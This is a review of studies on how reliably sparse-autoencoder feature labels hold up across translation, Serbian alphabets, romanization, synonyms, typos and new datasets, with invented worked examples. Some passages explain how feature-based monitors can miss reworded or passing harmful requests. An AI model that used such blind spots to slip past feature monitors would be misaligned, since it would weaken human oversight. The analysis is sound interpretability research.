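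3. Karne paired each sentence with an unrelated one of similar length in the same language and alphabet. With four versions of each original, paraphrase and unrelated partner, this made 3,600 texts.
4. Karne ran the texts through Gemma and recorded which SAE features fired on the last token of each. There was one SAE for each of the model's 62 layers, with 16,384 features.
5. Neuronpedia supplied the labels, which were available for layers 16, 31, 40 and 53. Two explainers had written them: Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, the site's default. The miss rates below are for features with Claude's labels unless stated otherwise.

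Karne tested a feature's label on a sentence only if the feature fired on both the English original and the Russian paraphrase. The two texts differ in words, grammar and letters, so a feature that fires on both probably responds to something in their meaning. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, then sorted the labels, and Karne dropped those that did not describe content, which were a third of the total. Most of the dropped labels described spelling, formatting or specific tokens. At layer 53, this left 555 features and 1,392 feature-sentence pairs.

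The high correction rate for Serbian paraphrases barely affects the main results, because the Serbian miss rates below come from the professional translations.

### Overlap and miss rate in a small example

The study uses one measure for whole sets of features and another for labelled features. Suppose that the sentence "The doctor closed the clinic" activates these invented features:

| Invented feature | English original | Russian paraphrase | Serbian Latin | Serbian Cyrillic |
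|---|---|---|---|---|
| medicine | fires | fires | fires | fires |
| closures | fires | fires | fires | silent |
| buildings | fires | fires | silent | silent |
| English words | fires | silent | silent | silent |
| Slavic grammar | silent | fires | fires | fires |
| Cyrillic letters | silent | fires | silent | fires |

The Jaccard index is the same measure as intersection over union, applied to sets of features instead of pixels. If *F*(*s*) is the set of features that fire on text *s*, the index for two texts is

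$$J(s, s') = \frac{|F(s) \cap F(s')|}{|F(s) \cup F(s')|}$$

In the example, three features fire on both the English original and the Russian paraphrase, and six fire on at least one of them, so the index is 3/6, or 0.50.

For the miss rate, let *P* be the set of feature-sentence pairs that passed the selection. The miss rate for version *v* is the share of these pairs in which the feature stays silent on that version of the sentence:

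$$\text{miss rate}(v) = \frac{|\{(i, s) \in P : i \notin F(s_v)\}|}{|P|}$$

Only the features labelled "medicine", "closures" and "buildings" fire on both the English original and the Russian paraphrase, so *P* contains three pairs. One of these features does not fire on Serbian in Latin script, a miss rate of 33%. Two do not fire on Serbian in Cyrillic script, a miss rate of 67%.

### Translated sentences share many features

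Averaged over all layers of Gemma 3 27B, the overlap was as follows.

| What differs between the texts | Texts compared | Average Jaccard index |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | Serbian Cyrillic and Serbian Latin | 0.73 |
| Wording | English original and paraphrase | 0.63 |
| Language | Serbian Cyrillic and Russian | 0.50 |
| Alphabet, wording and language | English original and Russian paraphrase | 0.39 |
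| All of these and meaning | English original and unrelated Russian sentence | 0.13 |

At layer 31, a text activates about 22 features on average. If two texts activate 22 each, an index of 0.39 means they share about 12, and 0.13 means they share about 5. Many features therefore still fire when only the meaning stays the same. The overlap between texts with the same meaning peaks at 0.57 in the lower-middle layers and then declines. Karne found a similar pattern in smaller Gemma models and in Llama 3.1 8B.

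A change of alphabet affects the active features less than a paraphrase does. The earlier study, which did not test any labels, found the same with 30 sentences and SAEs for five Gemma models. The average overlap was 0.58 for the same sentence in the two alphabets, about 0.54 for paraphrases in the same alphabet, and 0.28 for unrelated Serbian sentences in different alphabets. The overlap between alphabets rose with model size, from 0.50 in the smallest to 0.65 in the largest.

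### Misses by language and alphabet

High overlap between whole sets still leaves room for individual features to fall silent. These are the miss rates for features with content labels:

| Layer | English paraphrase | Russian original | Serbian Latin | Serbian Cyrillic | Cyrillic rate divided by Latin rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% | 1.02 |
| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% | 1.11 |
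| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% | 1.17 |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% | 1.35 |

English paraphrases have the lowest miss rate in every layer and Serbian Cyrillic has the highest. The English rate falls with depth, the Russian rate stays roughly flat, and both Serbian rates end higher than they began. Karne says the features miss Serbian up to four times as often as English. This is the ratio of the average of the two Serbian rates at layer 53 (30.1%) to the lowest English rate in the table. The Serbian average is twice the Russian rate.

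Few of these features fire indiscriminately in the later layers. At layers 40 and 53, they did not fire on about 95% of unrelated sentences in Serbian Latin. At layer 16 the figure was only 77%, so some of them fire on nearly a quarter of unrelated sentences, and a label describing content is doubtful for such features in any language.

The two alphabets have nearly equal rates at layer 16, and the difference grows with depth. Karne estimated the uncertainty with a bootstrap that resampled whole features, because several pairs can involve the same feature. The 95% interval for the ratio is 1.23 to 1.48 at layer 53 and 1.01 to 1.20 at layer 31, which only just excludes equal rates. These intervals don't include the uncertainty from which 300 sentences were tested. In a side comparison of corrected and uncorrected Serbian paraphrases, resampling sentences instead of features made the intervals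 about twice as wide. If the same applied here, the difference between alphabets would still be clear at layer 53 but not at layer 31.

Cyrillic has the higher miss rate for every group of topics, with ratios between 1.14 and 1.23 when Karne pooled the four layers. Serbian paraphrases gave similar results, so the higher rate doesn't depend on the wording.

The pattern also appears in smaller models. The table shows the deepest layer tested in each, using features with Gemini's labels.

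| Model | Layer | English paraphrase | Russian original | Serbian Latin | Serbian Cyrillic | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 22 | 5.9% | 14.1% | 49.4% | 58.2% | 1.18 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 41 | 10.0% | 13.6% | 27.9% | 37.3% | 1.33 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 53 | 7.9% | 12.9% | 22.3% | 30.3% | 1.36 |

Larger models have much lower miss rates for Serbian, but the ratio between the miss rates for the two alphabets does not shrink. The figures for the 1B model are imprecise (the interval for Serbian Cyrillic runs from 44% to 74%). Each model also has its own SAEs, so model size may not be the only cause.

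### Training frequency as an explanation

Karne suggests that features are less reliable on forms of text the model saw less often in training, and cites as evidence each language's share of Common Crawl, a large public collection of web pages. The miss rates in this table are averages over the four layers.

| Version | Share of Common Crawl | Tokens per word | Average miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
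| English | 40–45% | 1.24 | 10.1% |
| Russian | 5–9% | 1.88 | 15.3% |
| Serbian Latin | 0.15–0.2% for both alphabets together | 1.98 | 22.2% |
| Serbian Cyrillic | (see above) | 2.26 | 26.1% |

Karne relies on an estimate from a 2016 panel debate that Serbian online is about 70% Latin and 30% Cyrillic. The earlier study had assumed that Serbs use the two alphabets about equally in everyday life, and that a large training corpus would therefore contain the same material in both. The explanation for the alphabet gap holds only if Gemma's training data does not contain the same material in both, and Google has not published the exact make-up of that data.

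The evidence is a correlation across four versions, and other properties put them in the same order. Tokens per word matches that order exactly. Tokenizers tend to keep common strings whole and split rare ones, so the number of tokens partly reflects frequency, but it could also have its own effect. Karne tested this by checking whether sentences that need many more tokens in Cyrillic than in Latin also have less overlap between the two. They have only slightly less (the correlation is −0.17, which accounts for 3% of the variation), so token counts are unlikely to explain why some sentences overlap less than others. However, Cyrillic needs more tokens for almost every sentence, and the test can't detect an effect shared by all Cyrillic text. It also measures the overlap of all active features instead of the miss rate for labelled ones.

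Frequency could also matter in Gemma's training or the SAEs' training. Gemma may have learned weaker representations of Serbian Cyrillic, or the SAEs may have been trained on too little of it to learn features that cover it. Training several SAEs on the same model, with different shares of Cyrillic text, would help separate these possibilities. Training small language models on different mixtures of text would test the frequency explanation directly.

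### How the choice of features affects the gap

Choosing features that fire in both English and Russian makes features seem less reliable in Serbian than they are. Suppose 100 features represent one topic. Seventy fire in all three languages, ten are silent only in English, ten only in Russian and ten only in Serbian, so 10% are silent in each language. If a researcher keeps only the features that fire in English and Russian, 80 remain. Ten of these, or 12.5%, are silent in Serbian, and none is silent in the other two languages. Choosing features that fire in English and Serbian would produce the same gap for Russian.

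In the real study, the miss rates for English and Russian are above zero because they were measured on a different wording of the sentences than the one used to select the features. But the two wordings are still in the same language and alphabet, so English and Russian keep their advantage. The measured gap between Serbian and the other languages is therefore best treated as an upper bound. Repeating the test with features selected using English and Serbian would show how much of the gap comes from the selection.

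This problem doesn't affect the comparison of alphabets, because the selection used neither Serbian version. It used English, which is written in Latin letters, and Russian, which is written in Cyrillic. If anything, the selection should favour Serbian Cyrillic, since Serbian and Russian are related and have many similar words.

Every pair starts from an English sentence on which the feature fired, so the test excludes sentences that contain the labelled concept but don't activate the feature. This selection also means that 7.3% is not the labels' miss rate in English generally. Huang and colleagues' audit of GPT-2 neurons included such cases, and the miss rate there was 36%.

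Karne reads each feature only at the last token, which is a full stop in most of the example sentences in the paper. A feature for mice might fire on the word "mice" in all four versions but still be active at the full stop in only three. The label "mice" would then be accurate, and the miss would occur because the feature turned off before the full stop. Word order could cause some such misses between English and Serbian, but not between the two Serbian versions, which have the same words in the same order. The overlap results held up when Karne combined tokens in other ways, but this check covered whole sets of features, not miss rates.

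A miss can also come from a slightly weaker response, because each feature in these SAEs has its own threshold and its activation is zero below it. At layer 31, about 12% of firings were within 10% of the threshold, so a small drop would have reduced them to zero. A related feature may also fire instead of the one being tested. An SAE could have one illness feature that favours English and another that favours Serbian, both labelled "diseases and conditions". The model would then represent the concept equally well in the two languages, and the misses would come from how the SAE divides it up. Monitoring only the English-favouring feature would still miss Serbian text that monitoring both would catch.

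### Whether the labels fitted the sentences

The wording of a label affects the miss rate only by determining whether a feature stays in the test after the sorting step. The calculation then uses only whether the feature fires, so replacing the label "mice" with "airport" would leave that feature's miss rate exactly the same.

Karne repeated the analysis without the sorting step, restoring the features with labels about spelling and formatting. The ratio between the alphabets hardly changed at any layer. At layer 53, the miss rate for Serbian Latin was 24.3% without sorting and 25.6% with it. This miss rate changed most at layer 16, where it was 14.4% without sorting and 20.8% with it. The features removed by sorting at that layer fired on about 25 sentences each on average, compared with fewer than four for the features kept.

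Karne correctly concludes that the sorting did not create the gap between alphabets. But the result also suggests that the test measures the range of the features more than the quality of their labels. The agreement between Claude's and Gemini's labels has the same limitation. At layer 53, the ratio between the alphabets is 1.35 for one explainer and 1.36 for the other, but both labelled the same features, and their labels only affected which features stayed in the test.

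A miss counts against a label only if the label applies to the sentence. Karne's examples vary a lot in this respect:

| Claude's label | What the sentence is about | Version on which the feature stayed silent |
|---|---|---|
| mice | Mice that used to be diabetic | Serbian Cyrillic |
| airport | Timbuktu, a poor town that attracts tourists and has an airport | Serbian Cyrillic |
| Banking and financial institutions | The only bank on a group of islands | Serbian Latin |
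| musical instruments | How to move a bow | Serbian Cyrillic |
| historical events | A photographer who died in hospital | Serbian Cyrillic |
| news and politics | Unconfirmed cases of bird flu in Croatia and Denmark | Serbian Latin |
| emergency preparedness | Negotiators and the unclear demands of prisoners | Serbian Cyrillic |

"Mice", "airport" and the label about banking clearly predict that the feature will fire. "Emergency preparedness" hardly does, so the feature's failure to fire on the Serbian version is not evidence against that label. The feature did fire on the English version, which the label hardly predicts either, so the label was already too narrow in English.

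An appendix reports a hand check of 60 misses, 15 from each layer. In 50 of them, the label accurately described the feature's top-activating examples. But the labelled concept was clearly present in only 25 of the 60 sentences and partly present in another 10. It was absent from the other 25 (42%), so the label gave no reason to expect the feature to fire on them. The sample is small, and the 95% interval for the share of sentences that clearly contain the concept is 30% to 54%.

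Multiplying the miss rate by 42%, the share of misses where the concept is clearly present, would not reliably correct it, because the concept may also be absent from some of the sentences on which the feature fired. Suppose that 35 of 100 pairs are misses, as with Serbian Cyrillic at layer 53, and that the concept is clearly present in 15 of them. If it is also present in all 65 pairs where the feature fired, the corrected miss rate is 15/80, or 19%. If it is present in only about 27 of those pairs (42%), the corrected rate is 15/42, or 36%, which is close to the original 35%. Checking a sample of the pairs where the feature fired would show how much correction the miss rate needs.

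The gap between the alphabets still holds after the hand check, because the Latin and Cyrillic versions of a sentence contain the same concepts and differ only in their letters. The check does weaken the claim that accurate content labels fail this often. At least some do, since the "mice" feature can fail to activate on Cyrillic text and a reader couldn't tell this from its label.

### Other languages rewritten in Latin letters

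A change of alphabet has a much larger effect in Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*. They used a program to rewrite sentences in Hindi, Chinese and other languages in Latin letters, a process called romanization. They then looked for neurons and SAE features that fire mostly on one language. Their measure starts from how often a neuron or feature fires on each language *k*. If *p<sub>k</sub>* is that rate divided by the sum of the rates for all languages, the entropy is

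$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k$$

A neuron that fires equally often on all four languages has an entropy of 1.39, using natural logarithms. If 97% of its firing is on Hindi and 1% is on each of the other languages, the entropy is 0.17. Verma and colleagues kept the low-entropy neurons and features and called them "language-associated".

They did this separately for normal and romanized text and compared the resulting sets. The Jaccard index was typically below 0.3, and the overlap between romanized text and English was close to zero. Romanized Hindi therefore activates a set of language-associated features that is mostly separate from those of both normal Hindi and English. Even removing the accents from the romanized text changed most of the set. Shuffling the words of a sentence had much less effect, and the index often stayed above 0.7 for languages with a distinctive script.

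Most of the work used small models with one or two billion parameters, but the overlap was also low in Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B, which can translate romanized text reasonably well. Poor understanding of romanized text therefore does not fully explain the low overlap.

These figures are very different from the 0.73 overlap between the Serbian alphabets, but the two studies measured different things. Karne counted every feature that fired at the end of a sentence, including those for its topic. Verma and colleagues kept only neurons and features specific to one language, and a language is easy to recognise by its script. Karne also points out that romanized text is largely artificial and that models rarely encounter it, while Serbs write in both alphabets. Romanization therefore makes the text unfamiliar as well as changing its letters.

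Verma and colleagues did not test any labels, and labels for the neurons and features they studied would probably be about languages instead of topics. Their results suggest how such labels could be wrong. If a feature fires on Hindi in its usual script, Devanagari, but not on romanized Hindi, the label "Hindi text" is too broad, and "Devanagari letters" might describe it better. An explainer given only Hindi in Devanagari has no evidence for choosing between the two labels.

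## Labelled features under synonyms, typos and other unfamiliar text

Replacing a word with a synonym changes a text far less than translating it does, because the language, alphabet and grammar stay the same. Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, found that one synonym is enough to change about 30% of the features that fire most strongly on a short text. But none of the features they tracked individually switched on or off.

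### Replacing one word

Li and colleagues tested five SAEs for three models. Their texts were 5 to 30 tokens long and included news headlines, sentences from film reviews and requests to a chatbot. GPT-4.1 mini wrote 50 variants of each text, replacing one word with a synonym each time. The researchers added "The previous sentence is about" to the end of the text and recorded the features at the last token, where the model is about to name the subject.

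If *I<sub>k</sub>*(*x*) is the set of the *k* features with the highest activations on text *x*, and *x*′ is the variant, the overlap is

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{|I_k(x) \cap I_k(x')|}{k}$$

They based *k* on the number of features that fire on an unrelated comparison text. They followed the five individual features with the highest activations on the original text to look for ones that switch off, and the five with the lowest to look for ones that switch on.

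| Model | Features in the SAE | Overlap after one synonym | Tracked features that switched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 16,000 | 73.4% | 0% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 65,000 | 70.9% | 0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 16,000 | 71.5% | 0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 131,000 | 68.7% | 0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 131,000 | 66.2% | 0% |

For two lists of equal length, an overlap of *v* corresponds to a Jaccard index of *v*/(2 − *v*), so these results are equivalent to an index between 0.49 and 0.58. That is lower than the 0.63 Karne found for whole English paraphrases, which change more than one word, though the comparison is rough because the models and SAEs differ. One word is a large part of a headline with five to ten tokens, and a synonym would probably matter less in a long passage. The added instruction may also lower the overlap. After "is about", the model may be preparing to repeat the word that GPT-4.1 mini replaced,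 so some of the features at that token could reflect the choice of word rather than the subject.

### An example with ten active features

Suppose we replace "bought" with "purchased" in "The museum bought a rare painting", and a feature in our SAE fires when its score is above 1.0.

| Invented feature | Score with "bought" | Score with "purchased" | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| painting | 9.0 | 8.8 | |
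| museums | 7.5 | 7.6 | |
| buying and selling | 6.0 | 6.3 | |
| rarity | 4.2 | 4.0 | |
| past events | 3.1 | 3.0 | |
| wealth | 1.8 | 1.5 | |
| collectors | 1.5 | 1.2 | |
| auctions | 1.2 | 0.9 | switches off |
| informal wording | 1.2 | 0.7 | switches off |
| donations | 1.1 | 0.9 | switches off |
| contracts | 0.9 | 1.2 | switches on |
| antiques | 0.9 | 1.1 | switches on |
| formal wording | 0.8 | 1.3 | switches on |
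| volcanoes | 0 | 0 | |

Ten features fire on each sentence and seven fire on both, so the overlap is 70%. No score changes by more than 0.5, and the three features that switch off account for about 10% of the total activation on the first sentence. Anyone who tracked only the five strongest features, or features like "volcanoes", would see no switches.

The same thing could explain Li and colleagues' results, although they do not report how strongly the lost features had fired. In the Gemma SAEs, some features may also have dropped off the list while still active, because *k* comes from a different text. For example, a feature could have fallen from tenth place to twelfth.

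In the individual test, the zero for the five strongest features is more informative than the zero for the features with the lowest activations. Li and colleagues suspect that many in the latter group are dead, meaning that no input activates them. If so, their failure to switch on is not evidence of stability. Even so, the result for the five strongest features doesn't extend to weaker ones.

### Features close to the cutoff

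*Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) gives more direct evidence about weak features. In it, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (a different group from the one that audited GPT-2's neurons) trained SAEs on GPT-2 that keep only the *k* highest-scoring features for each input and set the rest to zero. In this type of SAE, which Li and colleagues also used for Llama, a feature can drop to zero because other features now score higher, even if its own score hasn't changed.

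For each feature that fired on a text, the researchers measured how far its score was above the cutoff and whether it still fired on a paraphrase. Among the features nearest the cutoff, 94.1% stopped firing, compared with 0.6% of those farthest from it. In the middle of the range, distance from the cutoff is a less reliable guide. In comparisons between a feature that stopped firing and one that kept firing, the one that stopped was closer to the cutoff about 73% of the time. In six other layers, this figure was between 75% and 85%.

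Common features, which fire on at least half of all inputs, nearly always stayed active when the input was paraphrased. Rare features, which fire on 0.5% to 5% of inputs, did so only 50% to 65% of the time, depending on *k*. This is a problem for labels, because the more stable features are unlikely to have a specific meaning. The study could not reliably measure features as rare as the Llama feature about user interfaces from Neuronpedia, which fires on 0.041% of tokens.

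Even adding a word can switch off features that should stay active. In *Beyond a Bag of Features*, Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) compared sentences such as "This is a shovel" and "This is a yellow shovel". A yellow shovel is still a shovel, so they expected the features on the word "shovel" to remain and some features for "yellow" to join them. But 20% to 60% of the original features typically switched off, and more did when they added more adjectives.

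Bolik and colleagues then looked at the scores of lost features that had been active on the text in an earlier layer. On the noun itself, about 80% had scores near zero, so the adjective had usually weakened the evidence for the feature without producing strong evidence against it. Some losses may be reasonable, such as when a feature for nouns that directly follow "a" switches off because "yellow" comes between them. The lost features also had slightly lower label scores than those that stayed, which suggests that the labels most likely to disappear from a list are slightly less accurate.

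### Reading a list of labels or watching one feature

In the museum example, three of the ten labels change although the meaning stays the same. "Auctions" and "donations" disappear, while "contracts" and "antiques" appear. Neither sentence mentions any of these four, so someone who reads the labels as a summary might draw different conclusions about the painting's origin when only the verb has changed.

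Showing each feature's strength would help, because readers could give less weight to features near the cutoff. A stricter cutoff would only partly solve the problem. With a cutoff of 1.4, seven features remain on the first list and six on the second, because "collectors" falls just below the cutoff.

When monitoring a single feature, the risk depends on how strongly it fires on the texts that matter. In the example, "painting" is safe, but monitoring "auctions" would catch the sentence with "bought" and miss the one with "purchased". Real monitoring may often resemble the "auctions" case, because a single dangerous request in a long message may not produce one of the strongest features. Li and colleagues' zero for the strongest features therefore shouldn't reassure someone who is looking for passing mentions.

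Changing the context or format of a prompt can affect features more than making small edits to its text. Mei and Ma (2026), in *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders*, altered 1,000 prompts in six ways and measured the features of 27 SAEs at the same part of the original text. Two of the changes were small edits to punctuation or words, and the other four added context, such as an irrelevant sentence, or put the prompt in a different format. Changes of context and format had the larger effect in all 27 SAEs. On a scale where the average change for each SAE is 1, the difference was 0.87, so these changes moved the features about three times as much as small edits.

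Mei and Ma measured only features that changed strongly and in a consistent direction, so their figures don't describe a typical feature. But the figures suggest that swapping in synonyms is a mild test. A feature that responds the same way to every synonym may still respond differently when the same request appears inside a form or after an unrelated paragraph.

### Typos and the number of active features

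Synonyms are ordinary words that the model has seen many times. *At the Edge of Understanding* (Suresh, Stanley and colleagues, ICML 2026) found that less familiar text activates more features.

The researchers first trained a small version of GPT-2, with 25 million parameters, on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories written by GPT-4. These stories should contain practically no typos, so misspelt text is new to the model. They then changed a chosen share of the words in each story by swapping two neighbouring letters, replacing a letter with one beside it on the keyboard, or using the wrong capitals, and counted how many different features fired at least once in the passage. With a typo in every word, the count in layer 6 was nearly 30% higher than on the clean text, and it rose almost steadily as the share of words with typos increased.

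Three controls support this result:

- The model reads one character at a time, and the typos don't change the length of a word, so both versions have the same number of tokens.
- The researchers repeated the test with 50 random sets of typos on 50 stories, and the results hardly varied.
- They retrained the SAE from three random starting points and got nearly the same results on a related measure of unfamiliarity.

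The Llama 3.1 8B experiment used a public SAE with 65,536 features and questions from MMLU-CF, a version of a general-knowledge test designed to exclude questions that models may have memorised. With typos in 75% of the words, accuracy fell from 53.7% to 46.3%, and the number of features that fired rose by up to 10.2%. The control for length doesn't apply here, because Llama's tokenizer tends to split a misspelt word into more pieces. A longer sequence gives more features a chance to fire, which could explain some or all of the increase.

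The number of distinct features active across a passage can also rise without more features firing at any one point. Suppose a story contains "the" four times, and the same features fire each time. If typos turn these words into "teh", "hte", "thr" and "tHe", the unusual letters in each could activate a different new feature in place of one of the original features. The passage then activates more distinct features, although each word still activates the same number. The average number of active features per token would show whether this happened.

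### Do the extra features describe the text?

Suresh and colleagues call the extra features "largely spurious", but they did not check any labels, and their method doesn't require the features to be interpretable. They count a feature as extra if it fires on the misspelt text and not on the clean version, so a feature labelled "misspelt words" would count as extra even though its label describes the text correctly.

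Such a feature is unlikely in the small model, because the SAE was also trained on clean stories. Its extra features must have learned to respond to something else. For example, a feature that fires on capitalised names in ordinary stories might also fire on "tHe". The label "names" would fit the stories but not the typo. This error would be the opposite of the misses in the Serbian study.

Llama is different because its training text almost certainly contained many typos. Its SAE was trained on a million conversations between people and chatbots, which probably contained them too. So some of the extra features may have accurate labels about spelling or informal writing. A hand check like Karne's, comparing the labels of a sample of extra features with the words on which they fire, would show how many labels fail.

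### Poor reconstruction as a rival explanation

Suresh and colleagues interpret the extra features as a change in the model's own processing. The features could also come from the SAE, which may be bad at rewriting activations it hasn't seen before.

In a simple example, a model's activations have three numbers, and a sparse autoencoder (SAE) has two features, one for each of the first two numbers. A misspelt word produces the activation (3, 3, 2), which the model treats as a single property. The SAE has no feature for that property, so both of its features activate at strength 3 and it reconstructs the activation as (3, 3, 0). Two features are now active for one property, and the squared error is 2² = 4. A missing feature can therefore cause both extra active features and poor reconstruction, so finding both doesn't show that the model has become confused.

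The main measure in *At the Edge of Understanding* combines the two. For a token with activations **x**, the "energy score" is

$$F(\mathbf{x}) = \frac{\lVert \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}} \rVert_2^2}{s} + \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x}) \log\frac{1-p_i}{p_i}$$

The first term is the reconstruction error divided by *s*, the median error on the SAE's training text. The second term adds up the activations *f<sub>i</sub>*, giving more weight to features with a low *p<sub>i</sub>*, the fraction of training examples on which feature *i* fires. A feature that fires on 1% of training examples has a weight of 4.6, and one that fires on 0.01% has a weight of 9.2.

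| Text given to the small model | Average energy score |
|---|---|
| TinyStories, clean | 527.9 |
| Modern poetry | 558.0 |
| TinyStories, typos in half of the words | 568.7 |
| Shakespeare | 600.4 |

Suresh and colleagues report that both the error and the number of features rise on unfamiliar text, but these averages don't show how much each contributes. Results from the small model can't separate the explanations either, because the model and its SAE learned from the same stories, so typos are new to both.

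Changing the SAE's training data while keeping the model fixed is a better test. In *Resurrecting the Salmon*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) trained SAEs for Gemma 2 on medical text alone. These explained up to 20% more of the variation in the activations than SAEs trained on broad data. Both kinds of SAE were trained on the same model, so part of the usual reconstruction error must come from the SAE. Nobody appears to have done this with typos. If training an SAE on a mixture of clean and misspelt text removed most of the extra features, the original SAE probably caused them.

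Results from linear probes also suggest that the problem lies in the SAE. Li and colleagues found that deliberately chosen changes to a text disturb its SAE features much more than synonyms do, yet probes on the model's own activations still detected the general subject almost as well as before. This test is coarse, because a probe for "business news" could succeed even if the model had lost many details. In an experiment with pictures, *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) reports an F1 score of 0.998 for a linear classifier on the original activations and at most 0.897 for combinations of SAE features. The classifier had an advantage because it was trained on labelled examples, so the SAE may not be responsible for the whole gap.

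An SAE's features can become less stable even as its reconstruction improves. When Huang, Jiang and colleagues raised *k* from 32 to 128 in their largest SAE, the reconstruction error fell from 1.35 to 0.89. But across their SAEs, the share of rare features that survived a paraphrase fell from 65% to 50%, because more features sat close to the cutoff. An SAE with a low reconstruction error on text with typos could therefore still have unreliable labels on that text.

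The fall in Llama's accuracy shows that typos affect the model, but not that the extra features cause the mistakes. Suresh and colleagues tried to test whether they do by training Llama further, so that its features on faulty speech transcripts moved closer to their average pattern on clean text. The share of questions it answered exactly right rose from 49.5% to 58.3% on the transcripts, but it also rose from 60.0% to 67.9% on the clean text. The gap narrowed only from 10.5 to 9.6 points, so most of the improvement had little to do with the text being unfamiliar.

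## Features for answerable questions and harmful requests on new datasets

A feature that still detects its concept after the text is reworded may fail to detect it in a different task. For example, someone might label a feature "answerable questions" because it separates answerable from unanswerable questions about encyclopedia passages, then rely on it for questions about equations or film stars. Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) tested features on new datasets in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* and found that their performance ranged from almost random to better than a linear probe.

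This study and a similar one from Google DeepMind used datasets with known answers and chose the features whose activations best separated the two classes, rather than choosing features by their labels. The results show how well features track a concept. They are only indirect evidence about labels, because a label that just names the concept would mislead people if the feature fails on new data.

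### Five kinds of unanswerable question

Heindrich and colleagues used five English datasets and chose their features using SQuAD, a collection of questions about short passages. They report accuracies on the other four only in charts, so most of the last column gives their written assessments instead of numbers.

| Dataset | What makes a question unanswerable | Test examples | Classifiers trained on SQuAD |
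|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | The passage covers the subject but lacks the answer | 1,800 | Best feature about 80%, probe about 90% |
| IDK | The question asks where an arrest took place, and the passage names no place | 484 | A few features match the probe |
| BoolQ | A yes-or-no question about chillies follows a passage about credit cards | 2,000 | Features do badly |
| Equations | The sum includes a letter with no value | 2,000 | Several features and the probe do well |
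| Celebrities | The question asks the age of a made-up person instead of a film star | 600 | A few features do well, the probe does badly |

These results come from layer 31 of Gemma 2. Both methods generally did worse at layer 20, and the equations, which were easy at layer 31, became much harder.

### A feature used as a classifier

The features came from Google's public SAEs for the chat version of Gemma 2, each with 131,000 features. Heindrich and colleagues ran the model on 2,000 SQuAD questions, half of them answerable, and recorded every feature at the last token. They searched for the features that best predicted answerability, testing each on questions held back from the fitting. For a chosen feature *i*, the classifier is

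$$\hat{y} = w\,f_i(\mathbf{x}) + b$$

where *w* and *b* are two fitted numbers that together set a cut-off. A linear probe has the same form but uses the model's activations directly, with a separate weight for each of several thousand numbers:

$$\hat{y} = \mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{x} + b$$

The main results use a feature's score before the SAE sets low scores to zero. At that stage the score is a weighted sum of the activations, so each feature is a linear probe with fixed weights, and the search picks the best of 131,000. A probe with freely adjustable weights should do at least as well as the best feature on the kind of data used to fit it, so its lead on SQuAD is expected.

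A feature's label is also less informative about scores from before the threshold, because the label describes when the feature fires, and these scores can separate two questions even if it fires on neither. With ordinary activations, Heindrich and colleagues found fewer useful features, though some still worked on new datasets.

### Good features exist, but SQuAD doesn't reveal them

Rewording the instructions around the SQuAD questions in five ways made little difference to the features or the probe, but changing the dataset made a large difference. The researchers still got more than 80% accuracy on every dataset when they chose a feature separately for each. At layer 20, the features that worked well for BoolQ, equations and celebrities differed from those selected using SQuAD. This is the third kind of failure described earlier, which calls for a different feature rather than a better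 label.

It is hard to know which feature to trust without correct answers for the new task. The three best features on SQuAD happened to transfer better than the others, but in further tests only the top feature kept this advantage. In his final report on the project, *Understanding SAE features using sparse feature circuits*, Heindrich says that no feature reliably beat the probe on all the unfamiliar datasets. The researchers could identify the features that beat it on the celebrity questions only because they could mark the answers.

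Sets of up to five features did better than single features on SQuAD, but on new datasets they did no better than the best single feature, and some did worse. Both methods could also do considerably worse when trained on BoolQ instead of SQuAD.

The study covers one concept in one family of models. Heindrich and colleagues found no good answerability features in the Llama 3 SAEs they tried, and the best features in smaller or less trained versions of Gemma 2 reached only about 70%. But Heindrich reports the same inconsistency in earlier work on cybersecurity, sycophancy and bias.

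### What an "answerability" feature might detect

The five datasets may not test one concept. In the celebrity questions, the text never gives the person's age, so the right answer depends on what Gemma remembers. A feature that detects whether the passage contains the answer should respond in the same way to the film star and the made-up person. It would then score 50% on this dataset while doing its job perfectly. These invented features show how easily the datasets come apart:

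| Invented feature | SQuAD | BoolQ | Celebrities |
|---|---|---|---|
| The passage contains the answer | works | works | chance |
| Question and passage share a topic | chance | works | chance |
| Well-known people | chance | chance | works |

Each of these features could look like an answerability feature when tested on only one of the datasets. A feature for "question and passage share a topic" would do well on BoolQ, whose makers created unanswerable examples by pairing questions with the wrong passages, but fail on SQuAD, where the passage is nearly always about the right subject. This could explain why training on BoolQ transfers so badly.

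The paper doesn't explain why features from SQuAD did badly on BoolQ. One possible cause is the classifier's cut-off. For example, a feature might score 6 and 7 on two answerable SQuAD questions and 2 and 3 on two unanswerable ones, so the classifier sets the cut-off at 4.5. On BoolQ's yes-or-no questions, the same feature might score 3 and 4 on the answerable ones and 1 and 2 on the unanswerable ones. It still ranks every answerable question above every unanswerable one, but the classifier calls all four unanswerable and gets half of them right.

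The same problem might affect the probes. When Heindrich and colleagues trained ten probes on different samples of SQuAD, the probes' directions were very similar, but their accuracy on the other datasets varied widely. Small differences in either the cut-offs or the directions could explain this. Reporting how well each classifier ranks the questions, as well as its accuracy, would help distinguish between these explanations.

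### Detecting harmful requests

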